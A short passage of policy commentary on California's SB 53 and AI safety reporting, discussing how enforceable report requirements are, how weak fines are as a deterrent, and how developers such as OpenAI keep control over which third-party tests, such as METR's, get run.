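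SB 53 also makes withheld reports easy to notice, because anyone can see that a developer has released a model without one. The attorney general doesn't need to know what the missing report would have contained. The fine alone is too small to make a large developer delay a profitable launch. An order to stop selling the model would deter developers much more, but courts might hesitate to issue one over a missing report.

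Tests that companies never run are the hardest problem to address. The European list partly solves it for the dangers the list names. For other dangers, someone outside the company has to be able to choose what to test, and OpenAI's terms for METR show how readily a developer keeps that choice for itself.
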